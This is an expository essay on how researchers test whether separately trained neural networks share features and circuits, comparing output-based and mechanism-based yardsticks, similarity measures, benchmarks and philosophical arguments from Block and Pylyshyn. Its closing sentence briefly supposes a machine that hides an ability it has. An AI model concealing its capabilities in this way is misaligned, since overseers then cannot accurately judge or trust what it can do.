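# Matching outputs versus matching mechanisms as the test of universal representations in neural networks

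## What can be the same in two neural networks

An artificial neural network is a function from inputs to outputs that depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks trained from different random weights end up with different weights, even when their architecture, data and training procedure match, yet they often perform almost equally well. Universality is the claim that such networks also share the same internal features or computing steps, or at least follow the same general principles. Testing this claim requires a way to compare the networks' internals, but researchers have often relied on comparing outputs, which is easier.

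### Layers, representations and circuits

Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, forms weighted sums of them, and applies a simple non-linear rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Each neuron in the layer computes one of these sums and applies the rule to it, and the result is the neuron's activation for that input. The list of all activations in a layer is the layer's representation of the input. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) stack these lists into a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. For example, a thousand images and a layer of 256 neurons give a 1,000 by 256 matrix.

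A single neuron often doesn't represent a single concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that InceptionV1, an image classifier, contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers therefore describe networks in terms of features. A feature may be a single neuron or a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on network internals, adds that a feature for a concept must predict the concept's presence, and that changing the feature must change what the network does about the concept.

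A circuit is a part of a network's computation graph that carries out a given behaviour. Its nodes are features or components, and its edges are the connections between them. For example, Olah and colleagues traced curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 back to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation are positive along the shape of a curve and negative or near zero around it, so the later neuron fires when many short tangent pieces line up. A circuit like this describes a mechanism, the causal steps that turn an input into an output.

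### Function, sample and mechanism

Two networks have the same function if they give equal outputs on every possible input. Testing every input is impossible for a network of realistic size, since there are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels per colour. Sometimes we can prove that two networks have the same function instead. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that reordering the neurons within a layer, and their outgoing weights to match, gives a network with different weight matrices and exactly the same function.

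Equality of outputs on a test set is a much weaker relation, and it is the one researchers measure in practice. Because a test set is a finite sample, two networks can match on all of it and still differ on other inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that high agreement may only reflect easy inputs, and that networks tend to disagree more on inputs unlike the training data.

The third relation is sameness of mechanism, where two networks go through the same inner steps. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates how this differs from sameness of function with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same sorted list for any input but reach it by different procedures.

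Even networks small enough to write out by hand can compute the same function by different mechanisms. XOR ("exclusive or") takes two binary inputs, a and b, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Network A computes it as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). One hidden neuron fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are on, and the output neuron subtracts the second from the first. Network B computes it as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). One hidden neuron fires if only a is on, another fires if only b is on, and the output neuron adds them.

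| a | b | A: a OR b | A: a AND b | B: a AND NOT b | B: b AND NOT a | Output of A and of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks compute the same function, since the four rows cover every possible input, but their hidden layers differ in more than labelling. Network A has identical hidden activations for the inputs (0,1) and (1,0), while network B keeps those two apart and gives (0,0) and (1,1) identical activations. So no rotation, rescaling or other rule can turn one set of hidden activations into the other. The networks also respond differently to interventions. Forcing both hidden neurons to zero on the input (1,1) changes nothing in network B, where they were already zero. On the same input, forcing just the AND neuron to zero in network A flips the output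 from 0 to 1.

The table also shows how a test set can mislead. Without the last row, a network that computes plain OR would match A and B on every remaining item, even though it computes a different function.

Many more than two formulas compute XOR. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether the evidence can single out one explanation of a network, counts 56 among Boolean expressions of depth three. A mechanistic explanation of an XOR network has to identify which of these formulas the network uses and where in the network each intermediate step is computed.

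Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built larger networks in the same way, using transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They hand-wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare the result with the correct sequence, and two use counting to find duplicates. They generated 100 variants of each procedure. All 600 models scored above 96%, so accuracy hardly distinguishes them, but comparing their activations does. On a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two models' procedures cannot be told apart from their representations alone, models with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and a sorting model paired with a counting model averaged 0.01. Sun and Toneva knew which procedure each model used because they had written it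 in, so the experiment does not show whether training alone produces such variety.

It is also debatable how finely to describe the "steps" being compared. Cognitive scientists have distinguished levels of description for this reason since David Marr's work.

### Agreement and error consistency

The plainest score for outputs is raw agreement, the share of test items on which two networks give the same answer. Its weakness is that accuracy alone drives it up, because two networks that are nearly always right will nearly always agree, whatever they do inside. Geirhos and colleagues therefore adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences for agreement between human raters, and named the result error consistency. It records only whether each network is right or wrong on each item. Observed agreement is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. If the networks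 have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors fall independently of each other, the agreement to expect by chance is

expected = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is the excess over chance as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two networks are each right on 90% of items and match in correctness on 95%. If their errors were independent, they would match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of items, so κ = (0.95 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.13 / 0.18, or about 0.72. Each network fails on 10% of items and both fail on 7.5%, so they share three quarters of their errors, whereas independent errors would overlap on 1% of items.

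If both accuracies rise to 97.5% and the networks never fail on the same item, they still match on 95% of items, but expected agreement is now about 0.951 and κ is roughly −0.03. The same raw agreement can therefore occur with heavily shared errors or with none. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) expresses κ as twice the covariance of the two correctness records, divided by one minus the expected agreement. Each network's accuracy is only the average of its record, whereas κ also reflects whether the two networks tend to fail on the same items.

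Geirhos and colleagues applied the score to people and to convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068, barely above chance, between a person and the network ResNet-50. Networks were far more consistent with one another. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different design families and have 121 and 18 layers.

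Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary condition for a similar strategy, but explicitly not a sufficient one. A low κ is therefore evidence against a shared strategy, while a high κ leaves the question open. Their remark that all the convolutional networks "seem to be implementing fairly similar strategies" goes beyond what κ can establish.

The score needs many errors to be reliable. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 trials per classifier and an accuracy near 75%, never above 90%, but two of the four experiments by Geirhos and colleagues used 160 images each. The score also counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so a network that labels a dog "cat" matches one that labels it "truck". *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) fixes this for language models with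 a variant that compares the probabilities each model gives to every answer option and then applies the same kind of chance correction.

### Comparing activations

Representational similarity measures score how alike two networks' activation matrices are for the same inputs, without comparing the networks' outputs. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted combinations of neurons in each network that correlate as strongly as possible across the two networks. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure how similar each network's activations are for different inputs, then compare the two patterns of similarity.

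Each measure deliberately ignores some differences between representations. All three ignore the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary. CKA also ignores rotations, uniform rescaling and constant shifts. CCA ignores all of these and any other invertible linear mixing of the neurons. What else RSA ignores depends on how one scores the similarity of two inputs. Researchers disagree about which differences a measure should ignore. Klabunde and colleagues report the argument that CCA is right to ignore such mixing because the next layer could undo it. They also report the objection that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, CCA treats all full-rank representations as equivalent.

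The choice of similarity measure matters even for XOR. Over the four inputs, the hidden layers of networks A and B have a mean canonical correlation of 0.5 but a linear CKA of 0.2. The layers share one direction, which carries the answer, and are uncorrelated in the other. Both scores are correct, but they weight the shared direction differently, and the networks' identical outputs don't indicate which weighting is better.

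### The universality claim

Li and colleagues made an early direct test of whether separately trained networks learn the same things. They trained four networks, closely modelled on the image classifier AlexNet, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers recorded every neuron's activations over the validation images, correlated each neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another, and paired the best matches. In the first layer, the correlations of the pairs ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some neurons had almost perfect counterparts and others had no close counterpart. Matching was best in the first layer and worst in the fourth. Groups of neurons in different networks often spanned similar low-dimensional spaces, even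 though the individual neurons differed.

Olah and colleagues made the idea a general claim in 2020: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors, and neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also explained that correlations like those of Li and colleagues could not establish the claim, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will correlate strongly across photographs even though they are different features. They thought the claim could be established by characterizing several features properly and then finding the same weight structure between them in many models.

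Olah and colleagues suggested that if universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models, a narrower but still possible science. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, is more pessimistic, saying that without universality each network could have its own procedures and the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed. That seems too strong, since a circuit in one widely used model is worth knowing even if no other model has it.

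*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) split the claim in two. "Strong universality" is the claim that the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training, and "weak universality" is the claim that common principles exist which each model realises in a somewhat arbitrary way. Later papers use the same terms differently. For Barez and colleagues, weak universality concerns algorithms and recurring computational patterns, while strong universality concerns representations, which are supposed to approach one canonical form. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a third version, from Bereska and Gavves (2024), in which strong universality means that all models necessarily converge on certain fundamental primitives, and weak universality means that models converge on similar features given the same task, data and architecture.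 That weak form is close to what Chughtai and colleagues call strong, so a report that "weak universality holds" can mean different things. The distinction Chughtai and colleagues draw is more useful here because it is based on what the networks share.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, argues that features recur across training runs only up to a rotation, meaning that two runs have learned the same features if some rotation of the activation space aligns their feature directions. By this criterion, two networks can share features even if their weights look unrelated when compared one by one, so whether features count as universal depends on which transformations one treats as harmless.

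Barez and colleagues judge weak universality to be better supported, because attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. They write that strong universality rests mostly on representational similarity scores, which recent studies have found fragile. The strong claim can therefore be no more secure than the similarity measures, and these are hard to check because there is no known correct answer for how similar two networks' activations are. Outputs do have a fixed meaning, and Klabunde and colleagues explain that if two networks' outputs differ by more than the final layer can account for, their representations must differ somewhere. Some benchmarks build on this and grade similarity measures by how well their scores track differences in outputs.

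Matching outputs do not imply matching internals, as networks A and B show and Klabunde and colleagues also note. Using outputs as ground truth for internal similarity could still be sound if trained networks with matching outputs seldom differ internally in the way that hand-built ones can.

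## The case for outputs as the yardstick

Some researchers grade similarity measures by outputs because the measures contradict one another. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out that CKA and a variant of CCA disagree about which layers of two networks are most alike. Popular measures disagree even about whether networks trained from different random weights learn similar representations. Because the measures ignore different things, choosing one by intuition partly determines the result, so the choice has to rest on something other than the activations.

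Outputs are the obvious candidate because their meaning is fixed. Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey that comparing outputs requires no decision about which transformations to ignore. Ignoring order makes sense for neurons but not for a classifier's outputs, because a network that gives "cat" a probability of 1 would then match one that gives "truck" a probability of 1. Many output measures also need no access to a network's internals.

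Outputs are also what people usually want to know about. Any two networks are alike in some ways and different in others, and *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) treats the important question as whether a difference affects function or only reflects how the network was built. It adopts the criterion that "behavioral differences should correspond to differences in internal representational similarity".

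A defender of outputs as the yardstick can accept the XOR example, because the argument doesn't require equal outputs to prove equal internals. The claim is that we should trust measures whose scores follow behaviour across many networks and many kinds of behaviour. Ding and colleagues don't expect a measure to match any single behaviour perfectly, since it should register every important difference between two representations and one test captures only some of them.

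### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues borrow two requirements for a measure from statistical testing. Its score should change when an alteration to a representation affects behaviour (sensitivity) and stay the same when the alteration does not (specificity).

They first tried both requirements informally on BERT, a language model. For specificity, they compared copies of BERT trained from different random weights. Under projection-weighted CCA, the CCA variant, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did better and could distinguish the other copy's seventh layer from the fourth or tenth layer of the same copy.

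To test sensitivity, they deleted a layer's principal components, the directions along which its activations vary, starting with those that vary least. They measured the damage with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations to judge the sentiment of sentences. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and guessing would have given 50%. A measure counted as detecting the damage once its score exceeded the usual distance between two copies of BERT. Projection-weighted CCA detected it after about 55% of the components were deleted, when the probe's accuracy was still 75%. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations as closely as possible onto the other and measures the remaining gap, needed about 85%, with the probe at 70%. CKA needed 97%, with the probe at 63%.

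Linear CKA can change very little when a layer loses a low-variance direction. Suppose a layer's activations have a standard deviation of 3 along one direction and 1 along another, and the smaller direction is deleted. Linear CKA drops only from 1 to 0.994, because it multiplies variances together and the larger direction dominates. The squared Procrustes distance, which is at most 2 when both representations are scaled to unit size, rises from 0 to 0.10. CKA would barely change even if the deleted direction carried the information that determines the network's answer.

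The formal test measures how well distances between representations correlate with differences in function. It needs a collection of representations and a functional score f for each, such as probe accuracy. Ding and colleagues take the highest-scoring representation, A, as a reference. For every representation B, they compute the distance d(A, B) under the measure being tested and the functional gap |f(A) − f(B)|. They then report the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps, which is 1 if both put the representations in the same order.

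On BERT, CKA did best when the collection mixed layers and random seeds, with a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for projection-weighted CCA. When the collection mixed seeds and deleted components, projection-weighted CCA did best, at 0.87, and CKA fell to 0.75. Procrustes was close to the best measure in both cases.

The next test corrected one of Ding and colleagues' early intuitions. It used 100 copies of BERT that shared their initial training and differed only in the random seed of a final round. The copies performed similarly on familiar data, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to expose crude heuristics. All three measures correlated with that accuracy (0.46 to 0.57), even though the researchers computed them only from activations on familiar data. Some of the sensitivity to random seeds that had looked like a flaw therefore reflected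 a real difference in behaviour. This is a good argument for judging the measures against outputs, since the activations alone gave no reason to revise the intuition.

The measures failed in other settings. When copies of BERT differed in their random seeds for both pretraining and fine-tuning, the measures' correlations with accuracy on two stress tests were between 0.03 and 0.24. For image classifiers tested on corrupted images, the correlations were about 0.05.

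If behaviour is what matters, one could measure similarity by differences in behaviour alone, without comparing activations. Ding and colleagues reject this because a few probes may miss differences that appear only on unfamiliar data.

### From accuracy to individual answers

The difference in accuracy between two networks is a coarse measure of how differently they function, since equally accurate networks can fail on different items. Bo and colleagues therefore compared networks answer by answer. They took 19 vision models, some of them untrained, and trained a new linear classifier on each model's activations, mostly from the layer before the output. They ran these classifiers on 17 image sets, which included sketches, silhouettes and noisy pictures, and compared the decisions using several measures, including error consistency. They then checked which of eight similarity measures grouped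 the models the way the decisions did.

Procrustes matched behaviour best, with a mean correlation of 0.70, followed by linear CKA at 0.64 and RSA at 0.52. Linear predictivity, a popular measure in neuroscience that scores how well a linear map predicts one network's activations from another's, reached only 0.26, and CCA only 0.19. The behavioural metrics also agreed with one another more than the representational measures did (0.85 against 0.75). Bo and colleagues take this as a sign that behaviour is the more reliable guide.

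Both results are weaker than they look. Two of the behavioural metrics are the same quantity on different scales, so some of the agreement among the metrics follows from their definitions. If two models differ in correctness on h of M images, the Hamming distance is h and the agreement score is 1 − 2h/M. The untrained models probably also inflate the correlations with behaviour, because they behave very differently from trained ones and the three best measures are good at telling the two groups apart. Separating trained models from untrained ones is much easier than ranking trained models.

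### Predictions against training histories

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph networks. Two of its six tests use predictions as ground truth. Both use ten networks that differ only in the random seed and score each of the 45 pairs with the similarity measure being evaluated. One test correlates these scores with the pairs' gaps in accuracy. The other correlates them with differences in the pairs' outputs, measured by both the share of differing answers and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the full sets of class probabilities.

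The other four tests take their ground truth from how the researchers built the networks. Three of them use groups of networks that differ, respectively, in the share of random labels in their training data, in how reliably an artificial shortcut feature predicts the label, and in how heavily the researchers altered the training examples (augmentation). A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. The fourth test compares layers within a single network, and a good measure should rate them as less similar the further apart they are.

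Measures that score well on one kind of test often score poorly on the other. These are the scores of five measures on the image classifier ResNet18. The first two columns and the last are rank correlations. The other three show how well a measure separates the groups, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Accuracy gap | Output difference | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
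| Soft correlation match | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Jaccard similarity | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| RSA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Soft correlation match, which pairs neurons that respond alike, tracks output differences better than any of the other 23 measures but can hardly order the layers of a network. RSA orders the layers well but tracks output differences poorly. On BERT, a measure that compares the ranking of each input's nearest neighbours scores highest on output differences (0.56) but near the bottom on random labels (0.34). The tests don't always conflict. On one graph network, RSA and Procrustes share the top score for output differences and also order the layers almost perfectly. Averaged over all tests, CKA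 ranks first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

Even the measures that best track output differences do only moderately well, with a top score of 0.45 on ResNet18. Procrustes scores 0.24 on ResNet18 but 0.70 in the study by Bo and colleagues, as one would expect if the untrained models made that study's task easier.

Later papers have taken training history as their standard. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) proposes "procedural correspondence" as the natural benchmark for artificial networks. A measure passes if it separates networks with different architectures or training methods and groups those built in the same way. The paper's corresponding author, Meenakshi Khosla, also worked on the study by Bo and colleagues. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) uses a similar standard and ranks RSA first,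 a soft matching of neurons second and Procrustes third, whereas Bo and colleagues had put Procrustes well ahead of RSA.

Judging by outputs and judging by mechanisms lead to different conclusions because behaviour reveals little about architecture. Bo and colleagues found that every behavioural metric separated trained from untrained models, but most struggled to tell convolutional networks from transformers. If only behaviour counts, a measure that separates these two families is responding to something irrelevant, but it is useful to someone who wants to know whether the families work differently inside.

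Building the ground truth into training also has a weakness, because it assumes that different training produced different representations. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues checked this assumption using validation performance, which is itself a measure of outputs. They also acknowledge that two networks with identical behaviour could still differ in their internal processes, which would distort the scores.

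### Reconstructing the input as a task

The functional yardstick would stand on firmer ground if representational similarity were itself a kind of functional similarity. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that it is. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be two networks' representations of an input X, and let Y be the correct answer for some task. The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) is the amount that Z₂ adds to what Z₁ already reveals about Y. The two representations are functionally similar for the task if neither adds anything to the other:

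I(Y; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(Y; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Two representations are functionally similar on a task if they carry the same information about its answer Y, and representationally similar if they carry the same information about the input X. Representational similarity is therefore functional similarity on one particular task, reconstructing the input. It guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer depends only on X, because representations that carry the same information about X must carry the same information about Y. Functional similarity on a task does not guarantee representational similarity, because two networks can keep what the task needs and discard different parts of the rest.

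In the XOR networks from the previous section, each hidden layer determines the XOR of the inputs, so neither adds information about the answer beyond what the other provides, and the two are functionally similar. For reconstructing the input, however, each layer adds information that the other lacks. If all four inputs are equally likely, network A's hidden layer leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the input on average, because it confuses (0,1) with (1,0). Network B's hidden layer removes that uncertainty. Likewise, A's layer removes the half bit that B's leaves by confusing (0,0) with (1,1). Both conditional terms equal 0.5 bits, so the layers are representationally different.

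Downstream layers can't extract information in arbitrary ways, so Almudévar and Ortega restrict the definitions to what a chosen family of predictors, such as linear maps, can use. Their similarity score is the share of variance in one representation that a predictor from the family can recover from the other, computed in both directions and taking the lower value. Enlarging the family never lowers the score, so two representations may look different when predictors are limited to rotations and nearly identical when any linear map is allowed. The old dispute over which transformations a measure should ignore becomes a question about what will use the representation, which is easier to answer for a given application.

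They tested this on 58 image classifiers. In fully connected networks, scores from rotation and rescaling accounted for 94% of the variance in CKA and 91% in RSA, so both measures behave much like tests of reconstruction. They then estimated functional similarity by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. The probability of high functional similarity approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1. But functional similarity was also often high where representational similarity was low.

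The argument makes the two notions continuous, but by widening "function" beyond the outputs that anyone compared. Ding and colleagues use accuracies, and ReSi uses accuracies and class probabilities. None of the classifiers outputs its own input. The XOR networks agree perfectly on the outputs that a benchmark would record.

The theorem also supports only the sensitivity half of the test that Ding and colleagues devised. If two representations differ in what they reveal about a task, they differ in what they reveal about the input, so a measure should detect the difference. The other half, specificity, requires a measure to ignore changes that leave behaviour alone. Such a change may still be a real difference in what the networks retain, and formal proofs about networks with identical outputs confirm that this is possible. A defender can narrow the gap by adding tasks, but once the tasks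 amount to reconstructing the input, the yardstick is no longer easy to compute and no longer measures what users care about.

### The last hidden layer

All of ReSi's tests except the one on layer order use the last hidden layer, which feeds the classifier directly, so outputs should constrain its representation most. An early layer affects the output only through the layers after it, which can compensate for differences or discard them. Good results on the prediction tests are therefore some reason to trust a measure on final layers, but much less reason to trust it on the early and middle layers, where researchers look for features and circuits. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and suggest checking other layers by testing whether probes on them behave like the full network.

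Networks with similar representations at the last hidden layer can still make different predictions because their final classifiers differ. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied image classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. Earlier work had suggested that such robust networks converge on the same representations. On ImageNet, four measures of similarity at the last hidden layer rose with robustness, but the networks' agreement on ordinary images fell to well below the level their accuracies allowed. Three of the measures were higher on images where two networks disagreed than on images where they agreed. Retraining only the final classifiers brought the predictions closer together, so much of the disagreement came from those classifiers.

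This partly supports using outputs as the yardstick, since comparing predictions revealed that the networks weren't interchangeable when the similarity scores suggested that they nearly were. But the predictions would have been a misleading way to grade those scores, because they diverged while the representations converged. Bo and colleagues avoid this problem by training a new classifier for every network, but this means they no longer compare the networks' own outputs. They also warn that a different way of reading out the activations could change which networks look alike.

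Khandait and Gerken's *From Layers to Networks* (2026) extends output grounding to earlier layers by combining the similarity patterns of several layers into one matrix per network before comparing networks. On ReSi's output test, this raised the best correlation for SmolLM2, a language model, from 0.57 to 0.74. On the harder of the two stress tests from Ding and colleagues, it raised the best correlation from 0.12 to 0.20. Layers spread across the whole network worked best for predicting accuracy gaps, so earlier layers carry a signal that can be tested against outputs. The deepest layers worked best for predicting differences in individual answers, as the objection would suggest.

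Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, change the functional score instead. A probe shows what information someone could extract from a layer, which may have little to do with what the rest of the network uses. They therefore disable groups of units and test whether similarity measures track the resulting change in the network's performance. This test still measures outputs, but it does so after intervening inside the network, which provides the kind of evidence that advocates of mechanisms demand.

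## The case for mechanisms as the yardstick

Universality matters to researchers largely because it would save work. If separately trained networks share circuits, someone who has traced a circuit in one network can expect to find it in the next, and can predict what will happen there when part of it is disabled. Matching outputs don't justify these expectations, because they concern the second network's internals. For example, a researcher who had worked out XOR network A would not find its AND neuron in network B. By the mechanistic yardstick, two networks are therefore alike only if they go through the same causal steps, and a similarity measure is good only if its scores track those steps.

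In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare this view to a change in psychology. Behaviourists, who dominated the field in the 1950s, held that stimuli and responses were enough to explain human behaviour. They could not account for abilities such as learning a language, and in the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and processes. Davies and Khakzar think most deep learning research still rests on the behaviourist assumption, although they regard studying behaviour and studying internals as complementary. Many of the arguments from that dispute apply almost unchanged to neural networks.

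### From matching outputs to a shared mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, formalize an argument they found in many comparisons of networks with brains. The argument assumes that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do, and concludes from an observed correlation that a particular model does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin reject the assumption. Researchers have grounds only for its converse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. Inferring from the converse and an observed correlation that a model does what humans do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

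The same reasoning applies to a pair of networks. Even if sharing a mechanism guarantees that two networks' outputs match, matching outputs don't establish that the networks share a mechanism. Guest and Martin give the example of a clockwork clock and a digital clock that look the same from outside and show the same time. Someone who assumed from this that both clocks work the same way inside could wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

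They also point out that researchers don't apply the premise consistently. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a network label a panda a gibbon. If a good match showed that a network works as people do, a failure like this should count against that claim, but researchers usually respond by proposing a change to the network's training or design.

A defender of outputs can answer that nobody intends a deduction. Guest and Martin concede that abduction, or inference to the best explanation, has the same logical form as the fallacy, and scientists use it all the time. What matters then is how much a match should raise our confidence in a shared mechanism, which Bayes' rule gives:

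odds of M after a match = odds of M before × P(O | M) / P(O | not M)

If networks with the same mechanism always produce matching outputs, and networks with different mechanisms do so half the time, a match doubles the odds that two networks share a mechanism. If networks with different mechanisms match 98% of the time, a match raises those odds by only 2%. Sun and Toneva's hand-written models are close to the second case, since their accuracy hardly depended on the procedure. Matching outputs are good evidence of a shared mechanism only where other mechanisms would have produced different outputs, and judging that requires some knowledge of the other mechanisms. Guest and Martin likewise hold that abduction works only when there are good explanations to choose between.

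Expecting a circuit found in one network to appear in the next is also an inference from one case to another, and facts about the cases have to support it. Guest and Martin take an example from the philosopher John Norton. We can infer the melting point of every sample of a chemical element from one sample, because elements are uniform, but we cannot do the same with wax, because waxes differ in composition. A test of universality has to establish whether networks with matching outputs are also uniform inside, so using the outputs as ground truth for the insides assumes the answer.

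Comparing activations instead of outputs doesn't guarantee that two systems share a mechanism. In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij (2025) contrast two projects that are both called reverse engineering. European alchemists and potters who tried to copy Chinese porcelain wanted a material with the same properties, so any recipe that produced them would do. One result was bone china, which contains ash from cattle bones. Guest and colleagues argue that reverse engineering a computer is a different task and that conclusions from one do not carry over to the other. They think neuroscientists treat similar properties as enough, as the porcelain makers did, when they infer what brains and networks have in common from correlations or structural similarity. By this argument, a high CKA score needs independent evidence of a shared mechanism, just as matching outputs do.

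### Block's look-up machine

The best-known argument that behaviour underdetermines mechanism comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which attacks the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is huge but finite, so Block imagines programmers listing every one in which at least one party's contributions make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with it and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks one that begins with all three sentences and types its fourth, and so on.

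Block's machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge types, but it only looks up its replies. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits the sensible replies to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a position he calls psychologism.

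Psychologism allows intelligent beings to work differently from humans. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but have very different psychological mechanisms. One species might reason directly over sentences of ordinary language, while the other first translates them into an artificial language that shows their logical form. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. They are a more useful case for universality than the look-up machine, because both species reason competently. A psychologist who found the translation step in one species would find nothing like it in the other.

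A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the lookup-table machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This may be right about the concept of intelligence, but the machine and the thinker would still have different mechanisms.

### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the distinction its standard vocabulary. In *Rules and Representations* (1988), he calls two theories weakly equivalent when they specify different mechanisms that produce the same input-output behaviour. As *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, strong equivalence also requires the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, which is the set of basic operations the algorithm is built from. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998) gives arithmetic as an example. Computers calculate in binary with special-purpose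 operations, so they can get the same sums as people without using the method taught in school.

Regularities in behaviour can also come from the material a system processes rather than from its mechanism. Pylyshyn describes a box that emits electrical spikes, in which a double spike normally comes before a single one. The order reverses only after a particular longer pattern. The box is transmitting English words in Morse code, and the regularity is the spelling rule "i before e except after c", which would vanish if the box sent French. An engineer could easily build a model that reproduces the regularity and would learn almost nothing about the box. Two networks trained on the same text may likewise agree because they have picked up the same facts about the text, whatever circuits they use to store and apply them.

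Evidence about procedures has to come from the steps between input and output. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that when rival programs behave alike, only indirect evidence about their intermediate states can decide between them. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of a 1984 book, Pylyshyn describes several kinds of such evidence. Psychologists recorded people thinking aloud, filmed their hands and tracked their eyes to find intermediate states. They also measured reaction times, on the assumption that a procedure with more steps takes longer. In the 1988 talk, Pylyshyn compares two theories that predict the same reaction times, one from a fitted equation and the other from the number of operations. Psychologists would prefer the second because it derives the times from the process.

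Reaction time isn't useful for studying a standard feed-forward network, because the network performs the same number of operations on every input. But researchers can read and change every activation in a network, which psychologists could never do with a mind. The evidence for strong equivalence that was hardest to get in people is therefore the easiest to get in networks, although it is still difficult to interpret.

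### One procedure, different errors

Differences in outputs don't prove a difference in procedure. Block notes that older objections to behaviourism had already shown something similar about intelligence. A paralysed person can be intelligent without behaving intelligently, and so can a machine that has the ability but also a reason to hide it.

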